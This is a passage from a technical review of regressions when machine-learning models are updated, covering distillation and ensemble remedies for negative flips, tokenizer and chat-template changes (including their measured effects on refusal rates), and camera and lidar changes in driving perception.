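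Bansal and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, which is to give extra weight in training to the cases that the old version got right. Yan and colleagues tried it with mixed results. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, it cut the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 3.78% and also lowered the error rate, but on the photographs of species it raised the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

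Focal distillation works better. Ordinary distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, including how confident it is in each possible answer. Yan and colleagues train the new version both to give the right answer and to stay close to the old version's output, and they make the second goal count for more where the old version was right:

loss = ordinary loss + w × distance between the new and old outputs

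w = α + β × 1[old version right]

With the usual settings, α = 1 and β = 5, cases the old version got right have a weight of 6 and cases it got wrong have a weight of 1. For two ResNet-18s, this weighting cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. For the update to ResNet-50, the negative flip rate fell from 4.89% to 2.90% and the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.32%. Training takes some extra computation because the old version has to process the training data too, but the new version takes no more computation to run.

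*MUSCLE* uses distillation to train an adapter, a small add-on that makes a new version of a language model more compatible with the old one. The adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40% when the underlying model changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Those two models share a tokenizer, so this was not an input change.

Weight interpolation, which Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues proposed for updates that add training data, needs no special training. A team trains the new version as usual and then mixes its weights with the old ones:

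final weights = a × old weights + (1 − a) × new weights

A larger value of *a* keeps more of the old behaviour, and the team picks a value that reduces negative flips without giving up the gain in accuracy. The mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original. But both versions must have the same architecture, so this method can't be used to replace a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50.

Other methods keep the old model running after the update. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* introduces backward-congruent reranking, in which the new model proposes several complete answers and the old model's scores are used to choose one. This suits tasks such as sentence parsing, where there are many possible answers and the right one is often among the new model's top few, but it can't recover a right answer that the new model didn't propose.

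Cao and colleagues combine the old and new models' predictions. In a speech recogniser, their method looks up 20 similar training examples for each word and gives more weight to whichever model did better on them. In one update, this cut the share of answers that got worse from 7.49% to 1.50% without lowering average accuracy. The method took about 0.46 seconds per recording, compared with 0.02 for the new recogniser alone. In a system that detects objects with a camera and lidar, where only the camera's detection model changed, the same approach cut system-level regressions from 2.64% to 1.70%.

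### Averaging out chance

Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new ResNet-18 with ensembles of 16 models whose outputs are averaged. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 1.70%. The old ensemble did not influence how the new one was trained.

Zhao and colleagues explain why this works. Suppose that a class's score on a particular image varies between training runs, with a mean of μ and a variance of σ². Averaging m separately trained models leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by m. The difference between an old and a new ensemble then has

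mean = μ_old − μ_new

variance = (σ²_old + σ²_new) / m

With 16 models in each ensemble, the typical random difference between the ensembles is a quarter of that between two single models. If the ensembles share an architecture and training data, their means are the same, so flips should almost disappear as the ensembles grow. Averaging more models doesn't remove the difference between the means when the architectures differ. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 to check this, and the differences between the copies' scores closely followed the predicted pattern.

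Running 16 models instead of one takes too much compute for most products. ELODI avoids this by training an ensemble of eight copies of the new model and then training a single model to match the ensemble's average scores on the ten most likely classes. The team releases only the single model. Training both versions this way reduced the negative flip rate from 4.30% to 2.11% for an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and reduced the new version's error rate from 24.66% to 23.10%. On news articles, the negative flip rate fell from 0.93% to 0.29%. Each release requires at least nine training runs. If the deployed version wasn't trained this way, Zhao and colleagues add a term that pulls the new model towards the old one's scores, which brings back some dependence on the old model.

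None of these methods was designed for updates that add new categories. Such updates tend to push the old categories closer together. To counter this, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterwards. Old categories must outscore the new ones without a bonus, so the model learns a wider margin for the old categories. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new categories, the method also uses focal distillation from both the old version and a separate model trained normally on all the categories.

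When ImageNet grew from 500 categories to 1,000, this method cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09%, compared with 7.61% for ELODI and 7.55% for the better form of focal distillation. Overall error hardly changed, but about two-thirds of the negative flips remained. The method requires one more training run and some tuning of the bonus, which takes less compute than ELODI.

### Copying the old model's mistakes

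A new version that imitates the old one may also imitate its errors, as Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019. One solution is to imitate the old version only where it was right, but when Yan and colleagues tried this on two ResNet-18s, the negative flip rate fell only from 6.44% to 5.25%. It fell to 3.90% when the new version imitated every case equally, and to 2.35% when it imitated every case but gave more weight to those the old version got right. They conclude that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples, so copying some mistakes is part of the method.

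The published error rates can be used to calculate how much the new version copies the old one. Subtracting the negative flip rate from the new version's error rate gives the share of images that both versions got wrong. The table shows the results per 10,000 images for the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

| Method | Old errors | Broken by the update | Fixed by the update | Old errors that remain |
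|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy (Yan and colleagues) | 3,024 | 489 | 928 | 2,096 |
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | 3,024 | 290 | 682 | 2,342 |
| No remedy (Zhao and colleagues) | 3,024 | 430 | 988 | 2,036 |
| ELODI (Zhao and colleagues) | 3,095 | 211 | 996 | 2,099 |

Focal distillation prevented 199 breakages but lost 246 repairs. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cases, since a newly broken emergency-braking response may matter more than several small improvements. ELODI prevented a similar number of breakages and kept the repairs, presumably because it trains the new model to imitate an ensemble of new models instead of the old model.

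Training a new model to copy an old one raises its error rate more when the old model is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested an old version trained on half of the photographs of each species, which had an error rate of 78.88%, compared with 35.95% for a normally trained replacement. Focal distillation nearly halved the negative flip rate, from 3.82% to 2.00%, but left the new version with an error rate of 66.91%. Measuring only negative flips would have made the method look successful. On ImageNet, where the gap between the versions was less extreme, focal distillation raised the new version's error rate from 24.66% to 33.06%. Yan and colleagues found a smaller but still large increase in a similar test, from 23.81% to 28.56%.

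### When the old model can't read the new input

Among these image studies, an experiment by Srivastava and colleagues comes closest to testing a worse sensor. They covered part of the picture in training images from one category, as a smudge on a lens might. They had to do this to over 80% of the category's images before the new version lost many more of the old version's correct answers. But the test images were clean, so the experiment is better evidence about bad training data than about a changed camera.

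How well the remedies work after an input change depends largely on what they need from the old model. Focal distillation needs the old model's output for every training example. A team that has each example in both the old and new formats can still generate these outputs, store them, and then retire the old model. Scenes recorded only with the new camera have no old output to copy, so distillation can't protect behaviour that appears only in those scenes.

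The outputs also have to be comparable. A classifier's list of categories usually stays the same when its camera changes, but a new tokenizer changes the list of tokens a language model can output. Cao and colleagues had this problem with speech recognisers with different output vocabularies. They matched old tokens to new ones by spelling, which raised one old model's word error rate from 31.44% to 41.06%. In that update, the version of their method that worked best with mismatched vocabularies barely reduced system-level regressions, from 3.49% to 3.39%, and made the new recogniser's transcripts worse. In another update that needed matching, the same version cut regressions from 5.59% to 1.70%, so the method can still work despite a mismatch. In both updates, the old and new recognisers received the same audio.

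Reranking and combined predictions need the old model to work on live inputs, which is feasible for text but not for a car that no longer has the radar its old model relied on. After a change of tokenizer, weight interpolation could average the weights for two unrelated pieces of text that have the same token number. A new camera wouldn't cause this problem, so interpolation might work there if the new model started from the old one's weights, but none of these studies tried it.

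ELODI can run entirely on the new inputs, so it is the easiest of the stronger remedies to use after an input change. But averaging removes only the random differences between versions, and a new sensor or tokenizer probably adds systematic ones. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they fine-tuned BERT-base again, ensembles cut the average negative flip rate from 4.31% to 1.90%, while distillation cut it to 2.99%. When they moved to BERT-large, distillation did better, cutting the rate from 4.57% to 2.91%, while ensembles cut it to only 3.63%.

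Some of Xie and colleagues' updates changed the input pipeline, although their study wasn't about such changes. RoBERTa and ALBERT use different tokenizers from BERT, while ELECTRA uses BERT's. On the four tasks with figures in the paper's main comparison, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa broke fewer cases than replacing it with ELECTRA, and ALBERT broke more than ELECTRA. The models also differ in architecture and training, so these results can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, but they suggest that a new tokenizer need not be the main source of regressions.

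## Experiments with changed tokenizers and prompt formats

In several experiments, researchers changed a language model's inputs, retrained the model and measured a loss in performance. Most of these experiments tested general abilities, and few examined refusals.

### One word, two tokenizers

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the word "dogs", which one tokenizer splits in two and another keeps whole.

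| | Pieces | Token numbers |
|---|---|---:|
| Old tokenizer | "dog", "s" | 412, 9 |
| New tokenizer | "dogs" | 7031 |

The old tokenizer splits "dogs" into "dog" and "s", so the old model uses what it learned about "dog" and what it learned about the plural "s" from thousands of other words. The new tokenizer turns "dogs" into a single token, number 7031, which in the old weights belongs to an unrelated piece of text. A team can fix that by giving the new token a sensible embedding, but other associations still break. The old model generated "dog" and then predicted whether an "s" came next, while the new one predicts "dog" or "dogs" in a single step. Every word after "dogs" also moves one position closer to the words before "dogs", which disrupts what the model learned about distances between tokens.

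Changing the tokenizer probably does more harm to a model's handling of numbers. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "1337" into "133" and "7", while some others split it into single digits. The piece "133" stands for 1,330 in "1337" but for 133 on its own, so a model that does arithmetic on such pieces has to learn when to multiply by ten. That skill is useless with single digits, which need a different method of carrying.

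Tokenizers also differ in how they handle mistakes. If someone leaves out the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days), the tokenizer of the older model mBERT still produces "gün", the word for day, as a separate piece. Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits the word across two pieces, "gü" and "ns".

### Four ways to change a tokenizer

Adding tokens disturbs a model least. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, did this for seven languages that existing tokenizers cut into too many pieces. Amharic text, for example, takes about three and a half times as many steps with Qwen2.5's own tokenizer. They trained a separate tokenizer on text in the new language, took its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the old vocabulary lacked, and added a row for each to the model's input and output tables. Each new row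 started as the average of the rows for the old pieces. If "dogs" were a new token, its embedding would start as

e("dogs") = (e("dog") + e("s")) / 2

They then continued training on text in the new language. The adapted models generated text in it two to six times as fast.

A team can also replace the whole vocabulary. The usual procedure copies the embedding of every token that appears in both vocabularies. Each remaining token gets the average of the embeddings of the old tokens that make it up, or random values if no old tokens fit. Further training is then needed to make the new embeddings work with the network's existing layers.

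Distillation can guide that repair, with the original model as teacher and the converted copy as student. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) treats a tokenizer change as self-distillation. Ordinary distillation is difficult to apply here because it compares the two models' probabilities token by token, and their tokens no longer correspond.

Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, get around this by comparing bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 20%, "dogs" 5% and "door" 10%, and no other likely token starts with "d". The probability that the next byte is "d" is then 35%. After "do", the probability of "g" is 25/35, or 71%. In general,

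P(next byte | bytes so far) = P(bytes so far, then next byte) / P(bytes so far)

where each probability on the right is a sum over all the token sequences that begin with those bytes. The exact sum is expensive, so Singh and colleagues approximate it. During training the student has an extra output layer that predicts bytes, which they remove afterwards.

Other methods align the two models' text in chunks. *CSD* (2026) builds a shared set of possible continuations for each chunk and compares the models' probabilities over that set. Some earlier methods used only the tokens in both vocabularies, so the teacher gave the student no guidance on the others.

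The last option is to pretrain a new model from scratch. Nothing is left over from the old tokenizer, but the new model also inherits none of the old model's behaviour, so the team has to train every ability and safeguard again.

### What replacing a vocabulary cost

Singh and colleagues replaced the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 3B, a chat model with about 3 billion parameters, with the Qwen2 tokenizer and compared several ways of training the model afterwards. They also tried a tokenizer that treats every byte as a token. MinED is a distillation method that pairs old and new tokens by how similarly they are spelled.

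| Tokenizer and training | General knowledge (MMLU) | English exams | Chinese exams | Following instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 60.5 | 35.3 | 42.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2, plain fine-tuning | 57.1 | 30.5 | 34.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2, byte-level distillation | 58.3 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2, MinED | 58.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2, likelihood matching and fine-tuning | 58.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 58.5 |
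| Bytes, plain fine-tuning | 39.0 | 26.1 | 35.2 | 24.7 |

This is one of the clearest experimental examples of a model that was retrained after a change to its input pipeline and got worse in a way that some tests would miss. With plain fine-tuning, the knowledge score fell by only 3.4 points, while the score for following instructions (such as a request for an answer of a certain length) fell by almost 40. A team that checked only knowledge might have released this model, even though at least 39% of the items on the instruction test must have gone from right to wrong.

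The better distillation methods preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, so the loss was avoidable. But every method lowered scores on the Chinese exams by about 7 points or more, even though the new tokenizer came from a Chinese company's model. The model trained with likelihood matching scored higher than the original on the English exams but 7.7 points lower on the Chinese ones.

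The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from changing the tokenizer, because it did not include a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data with its original tokenizer. Singh and colleagues also updated only a small part of the network's body, and note that training all of it might give better results.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues removed that ambiguity by training fourteen models from scratch, each with a different existing tokenizer. The models each have about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and share the same architecture, mix of training data and number of training steps. A token that appears in more than one vocabulary starts with the same embedding in every model that has it.

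Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The amount of text this covered depended on the tokenizer, from about 100 gigabytes for ByT5, which reads single bytes, to 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's tokenizer. The researchers also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness.

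The test starts with easy questions, such as the capital of France, that most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers then altered them in the ways real users do, with typos, missing accents, a foreign keyboard or decorative characters. The measure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

relative drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

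A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 25%. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Tokenizer | Accents, other languages | Noise, other languages | Scientific notation | Decorative characters | Average over all tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TokenMonster | 33% | 18% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 | 44% | 18% | 29% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 49% | 22% | 29% | 11% | 22% |
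| GPT-4o | 51% | 19% | 33% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55% | 24% | 30% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken | 47% | 21% | 43% | 54% | 27% |

TokenMonster did best, which is surprising because its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes from English text alone. XGLM's is about eight times as large and covers many languages. Altıntaş and colleagues think TokenMonster's consistency explains the result. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them alike. It also looks ahead before splitting text, and its design limits how many ways it can split the same word. The model therefore receives more familiar token sequences when the text is slightly altered.

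The paper presents this as speculation, since the tokenizers differ in many respects at once. TokenMonster's model was also less accurate on the clean questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching chance level. This may account for some of its advantage.

Any two models in these experiments can stand in for a product before and after a tokenizer change, since they are otherwise alike, although none was deployed or replaced an older version. Moving from XGLM's tokenizer to TokenMonster's would cut the average drop from 22% to 17%, which a team would probably consider an improvement. But the drop on decorative characters would rise from 11% to 51%. XGLM's tokenizer converts these characters to plain letters before it splits the text, and a team replacing the tokenizer could easily overlook this step. A drawback of the conversion is that the model can't reproduce the original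 characters.

A larger model doesn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average drop was 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### New tokens before and after training

When a team adds tokens to an existing model, it can measure the effect of the addition alone by testing the model before any further training. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*. They wanted the model to generate the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and compared eight tokenizers that turn such shapes into tokens. To check for side effects, they also gave the model 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

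Adding the new tokens without training changed none of the answers, so the score stayed at 77.4%. This is expected, because the questions contain no protein tokens and the model processes them as before. An answer could change only if the model wrote one of the new tokens. Adding an ordinary word such as "dogs" would be riskier, because existing sentences containing that word would start to use the new token.

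After training on 2 billion tokens, the seven models tested scored between 72.6% and 76.3%. Their reasoning also became much shorter, averaging between 331 and 379 tokens, compared with 661 for the original model. A regression suite that scored only final answers would have missed this reduction. It was similar whichever tokenizer the model used, so Liu and colleagues attribute it to the training recipe.

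Final loss on ordinary text, the usual measure of training progress, did not reveal a problem either. The seven models' losses were within about 0.003 of one another, while their MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 3.7 percentage points. The largest gap was 13 questions out of 350, and a test on the questions where the best and worst models disagreed gave p = 0.079, so the difference could be due to chance. The halved reasoning length is much stronger evidence of a change in behaviour.

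In *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss after adding a single token. They taught Llama 3.2 3B that an unused token means multiplication, using 1,000 examples such as 20 and 26 with the token between them and the answer 520. They trained one copy of the model with all its weights free to change, and another in which only the new token's embedding could change, which is 3,072 numbers out of about 3 billion.

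| | New symbol | Ordinary multiplication | Addition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100.0% |
| All weights trained | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Only the new embedding trained | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100.0% |

Training all the weights left the model unable to add. It answered 76.2% of the addition problems with the product of the two numbers, apparently because it had learned to multiply whatever the symbol. A team that tested only the new symbol and ordinary multiplication would have seen both improve and could easily have missed the loss.

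The training set contained only multiplication, so this was close to a worst case, and including a few addition problems might have prevented it. Pethkar and colleagues also taught seven models 100 invented words, such as "glor" and "zorp". Training all the weights raised the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text by between 0.51 and 11.59 nats, while training only the new embeddings left it unchanged. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worst, ending with a loss of 14.3 nats, compared with the roughly 11.9 it would have scored by giving each of its roughly 152,000 tokens the same probability. Most of the models also learned the new words less well when all the weights were trained than when only the embeddings were, so the settings were probably poor, and a careful team would do less damage.

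Training only the new tokens' embeddings protects old behaviour because text without those tokens still passes through unchanged weights. This method suits a handful of added tokens, but it protects less when a team replaces the whole vocabulary, because almost all text is then tokenized differently.

Between these extremes, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the embeddings, the output layer and the two layers at each end of the network. Their models got better at the new languages but worse at following instructions in English. The training text was ordinary prose without a chat template, so the template's markers never appeared in it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the weights of tokens absent from the training text drifted.

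To repair the damage, Yamaguchi and colleagues blended the retrained network with the original and copied back the original weights for the template's markers. This raised the instruction-following score by 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 13 for Llama 3.1, though both still scored below the original models. Without the copying step, Llama 3.1 scored 37% on school mathematics problems, rather than 58%.

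### Templates and refusals

Researchers have tested refusals more often after a change of chat template than after a change of tokenizer. In the standard early study, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on school mathematics using one template, then tested it with others. Some templates included a safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful but safe. The table shows how often the model gave a fully harmful answer to 400 direct requests for harmful help.

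| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with chat markers | Tested with chat markers and safety prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 0.42% |
| Chat markers | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The model that had seen the safety prompt throughout fine-tuning was the least safe when tested with it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can teach a model to comply with requests, and that it is more likely to comply when tested with the template used in fine-tuning. They recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards, which kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned with chat markers solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems when tested with the safety prompt, compared with 33.4% when the templates matched and 20.3% before fine-tuning.

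The results also show that a refusal score depends on the template as well as the model. The version fine-tuned with chat markers gave harmful answers to 1% of requests with the safety prompt, 11% without it and 34% in plain text. If a team tests refusals in one template and a customer uses another, the test is a poor guide to how the model will respond to the customer.

Models newer than Llama 2 show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models to imitate larger ones from the same family on harmless instructions. They presented the training data either in the chat template or as plain text, and always tested in the chat template. For each model, the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test, out of four, where its safety fell most.

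| Model and test | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template made the models more useful and less safe. It raised Llama's instruction-following score from 19.8 to 29.0, compared with 24.8 for plain text, so a team that measured only usefulness would choose the template.

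Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of safety mainly to the small model's template, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. When the small Gemma model had the chat template and its teacher had plain text, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 2.3 points. When both had the chat template, it rose by 35.3 points. The combination seems to matter more than either template alone, and the experiments don't explain why.

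A tokenizer change sometimes affects refusals without further training. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used a special token to mark hazardous passages in a model's training data. They taught the model to answer hazardous biology questions when the token came just before the answer, and to refuse the same questions without it. The company running the model would keep the token to itself.

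Without the token, the model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions. A user might still type the token's name into a question. The model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions containing the name if the tokenizer recognised it as a single token, and 97.3% if the company left the token out of the tokenizer it shipped, which split the name into five ordinary tokens.

The safeguard got stronger after the input pipeline changed, even though the weights stayed the same. The 8.5-point difference came from one missing entry in a vocabulary file, a change that engineers might well consider routine maintenance. The refusal rates cover only hazardous questions, so they don't show whether the model also refused harmless questions more often.

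### Safety after a new vocabulary

Few studies directly test how replacing a tokenizer affects refusals. Singh and colleagues used seven benchmarks, none of which measures refusals. Altıntaş and colleagues tested models that had never had safety training. Anthropic compared the safety of Claude Opus 4.7 with that of its predecessor, but the tokenizer had changed together with the rest of the model, so the comparison does not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

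Yamaguchi and colleagues used three safety tests, translated into the languages they added. One measures whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions. The other two measure whether it assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. Expanding the vocabulary and training on the new language improved most of these scores, but Llama 3.1's truthfulness score fell by 14 points. The repaired version scored slightly above the original. A model can do well on all three tests and still agree to help with a crime, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model refuses harmful requests.

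Instruction following collapsed after plain fine-tuning, and refusals might too, since developers usually teach both in the same late stage of training. This is still an open question, but a simple experiment could answer it. A researcher could give the same harmful and harmless requests to the original model and a converted one. A third copy, fine-tuned on the same data with the old tokenizer, would show how much of any loss came from the tokenizer change.

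## Studies of changed cameras, lidars and medical scanners

Some researchers study sensor changes by simulating the same scenes with two sets of cameras, others move models between existing datasets, and a few have followed a screening service through an equipment upgrade. None of them tracked one deployed model through a sensor change and retraining and then tested it on rare cases.

### What a new sensor changes

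To turn a camera's raw signal into a photograph, software fills in the missing colours at each pixel, corrects the white balance, adjusts the brightness, removes noise and sharpens edges. *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes that errors can build up over these steps and that some information is lost. Two cameras pointed at the same pedestrian can therefore give a detector different colours, noise and edges.

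Changing the lens can also cause errors, because an object covers k² times as many pixels when the focal length is k times as long (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *CoIn3D*). At twice the focal length, a pedestrian covers four times as many pixels, so a detector that judges distance by size would place them at half their real distance.

Mounting height has a similar effect. On a flat road, a point that appears at an angle θ below the horizon is at

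distance = camera height / tan θ

From a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a point 15 metres away appears about 5.7° below the horizon. If the camera is 1 metre up, the same angle corresponds to a distance of 10 metres. A detector that had learned to judge distance from the higher camera would place a car at that point 5 metres too far away. Kuang and colleagues argue that training at a single height causes this kind of overfitting, and that a new set of cameras normally requires new labelled recordings.

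A lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles, and the number that hit an object is roughly

beams on target = vertical angle the object spans / angle between beams

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, recorded the same cars and bicycles with four roadside lidars of 16 to 128 beams. A car 1.5 metres tall spans about 4.3° at 20 metres and 1.1° at 80 metres. The 16-beam lidar's beams are about 2° apart, so about two hit the car at 20 metres and perhaps none at 80. The 80-beam lidar concentrates its beams at road level and puts 43 on the car at 20 metres and 10 at 80 metres, while 80 evenly spaced beams would put only 14 and 4 on it at those distances. The 128-beam lidar returned almost the same number of points from the car as the 80-beam one, because its 48 extra beams point above the horizon. Beam count is therefore a poor guide to what a replacement lidar will detect.

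Performance drops first on small objects, which return fewer lidar points than large ones at the same distance. Even with the 128-beam lidar, a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car 40 metres away.

Cui and colleagues removed frames with fewer than 40 points on the target from their benchmark, because they couldn't reliably draw a box around so few points. This left 3,964 frames from the 80-beam lidar but only 1,145 from the 16-beam one, whose usable car frames stopped at about 20 metres. The rule makes sense for labelling, but a team that switched to a cheaper lidar and built its new test set this way would delete the distant objects that the new sensor could no longer pick out, and the test score might not fall.

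Lidars also differ in how often they scan. The lidar used for KITTI, a German driving dataset, scans ten times a second, while the one used for nuScenes, a dataset from the US and Singapore, scans twenty times. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly merge the last five nuScenes scans, which cover 250 milliseconds, because each scan is sparse. A car crossing the scene at 50 km/h moves about 3.5 metres in that time, which can smear its points in a way that is absent from single-scan training data.

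### Moving the cameras

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, a study led from Mercedes-Benz, simulated the same drives with two sets of six cameras. One set was positioned as on an SUV, and the other was 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a small car. They trained six detectors and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and false alarms. mAP is averaged over classes such as cars and buses, with each class weighted equally however rare it is.

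In the table, the SUV's cameras are the old sensors and the small car's are the new ones. For the third column, the researchers used a neural network to convert the SUV recordings to the small car's viewpoint and trained on the result.

| Detector | Old cameras, old model | New cameras, old model | New cameras, trained on converted recordings | New cameras, trained on new recordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
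| DETR3D | 51.6 | 29.7 | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 14.9 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 17.3 | 44.8 | 52.7 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 29.4 | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| BEVFormer-S | 59.5 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 50.8 | 52.1 | 61.1 |

The old models did much worse with the new cameras. Converting the recordings closed more than half of the gap on average, but nearly all of that improvement came from the first three detectors, while BEVDet gained only 0.1 points. A team planning to reuse its archive this way would have to test the method on its own detector.

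Even after training on new recordings, every detector scored 2.2 to 5.5 points lower than the old model had with the old cameras on the same simulated scenes. The loss probably comes more from the cameras than from the training, because other cars block a lower camera's view more often. The loss also wasn't hidden, since the average score fell. Embacher and colleagues published only averages over all classes, so their results don't show whether scores fell more for rare classes such as ambulances (0.9% of objects) and buses (1.1%).

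The detectors differ in how they use the cameras' positions. BEVFormer starts from fixed points on a grid around the car and calculates where each point should appear in each image. PETR labels parts of the image with codes for their position in space, and seems to learn the codes of one set of cameras. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that plans driving directly from images. After shifting the cameras by a metre, the researchers computed the position codes as if the cameras hadn't moved, and concluded that unfamiliar codes had caused most of the drop in performance.

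BEVFormer relies on accurate camera positions. *NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-camera stress test with disturbed camera positions, in which BEVFormer scored 28.00% on a combined measure of detection quality. The paper's own method, which learns to correct the resulting errors, scored 39.69%. A detector that copes well with a planned camera move can therefore still perform worse when a camera is bumped or badly calibrated.

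A wider lens reduced accuracy even more in a second simulation. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Porsche, tested four detectors on identical scenes replayed with 14 camera arrangements. Three of them failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training, for example 90° per camera instead of 65°. A commercial system might be less affected, because these detectors were weak to begin with, and the best averaged only about 16 mAP even on the cameras it had trained with.

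Training on a mixture of camera arrangements didn't solve the problem. Bader and colleagues trained one detector on recordings from six arrangements, keeping the total amount of data the same. On three arrangements not in its training data, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained specifically for them.

The study also proposed a measure of how different two camera arrangements are, based on the cameras' number, positions, angles and fields of view. The measure ranked the unfamiliar arrangements by difficulty fairly well for three of the detectors, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, but the correlation for the fourth was only 0.10. A team could use such a measure to decide which vehicles to test first, but it doesn't reliably predict how large the loss will be.

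There is less evidence on image processing. *UniISP* (2026) took processing software trained on low-light photographs from a Sony camera and tested it on photographs from a Nikon. A detector using the software's output scored 32.1 mAP for people, bicycles and cars, 2.1 points below a baseline that used raw images. Training on Nikon photographs gave the best result. *POS-ISP* (2026) found that processing tuned for a detector generally beats the camera's own processing in low light, which gives teams a reason to change the software even if they keep the camera. Neither result shows what happens to rare objects.

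### Lidars on taxis and buses

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) uses real recordings from two types of self-driving vehicle in Japan. The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several smaller ones around it. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars spread around its body, because a single roof lidar would leave large blind spots. The researchers, who work at the self-driving company TIER IV, labelled both sets of recordings by the same rules.

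A detector trained only on robotaxi data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus, compared with 62.0 for one trained on bus data. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the robotaxi detector for the bus. In one version, a larger model labelled the new recordings automatically.

| Training, tested on the bus | Average | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robotaxi data only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
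| Then bus data with automatic labels | 52.0 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
| Then 10% of the labelled bus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Then all the labelled bus data | 64.6 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |

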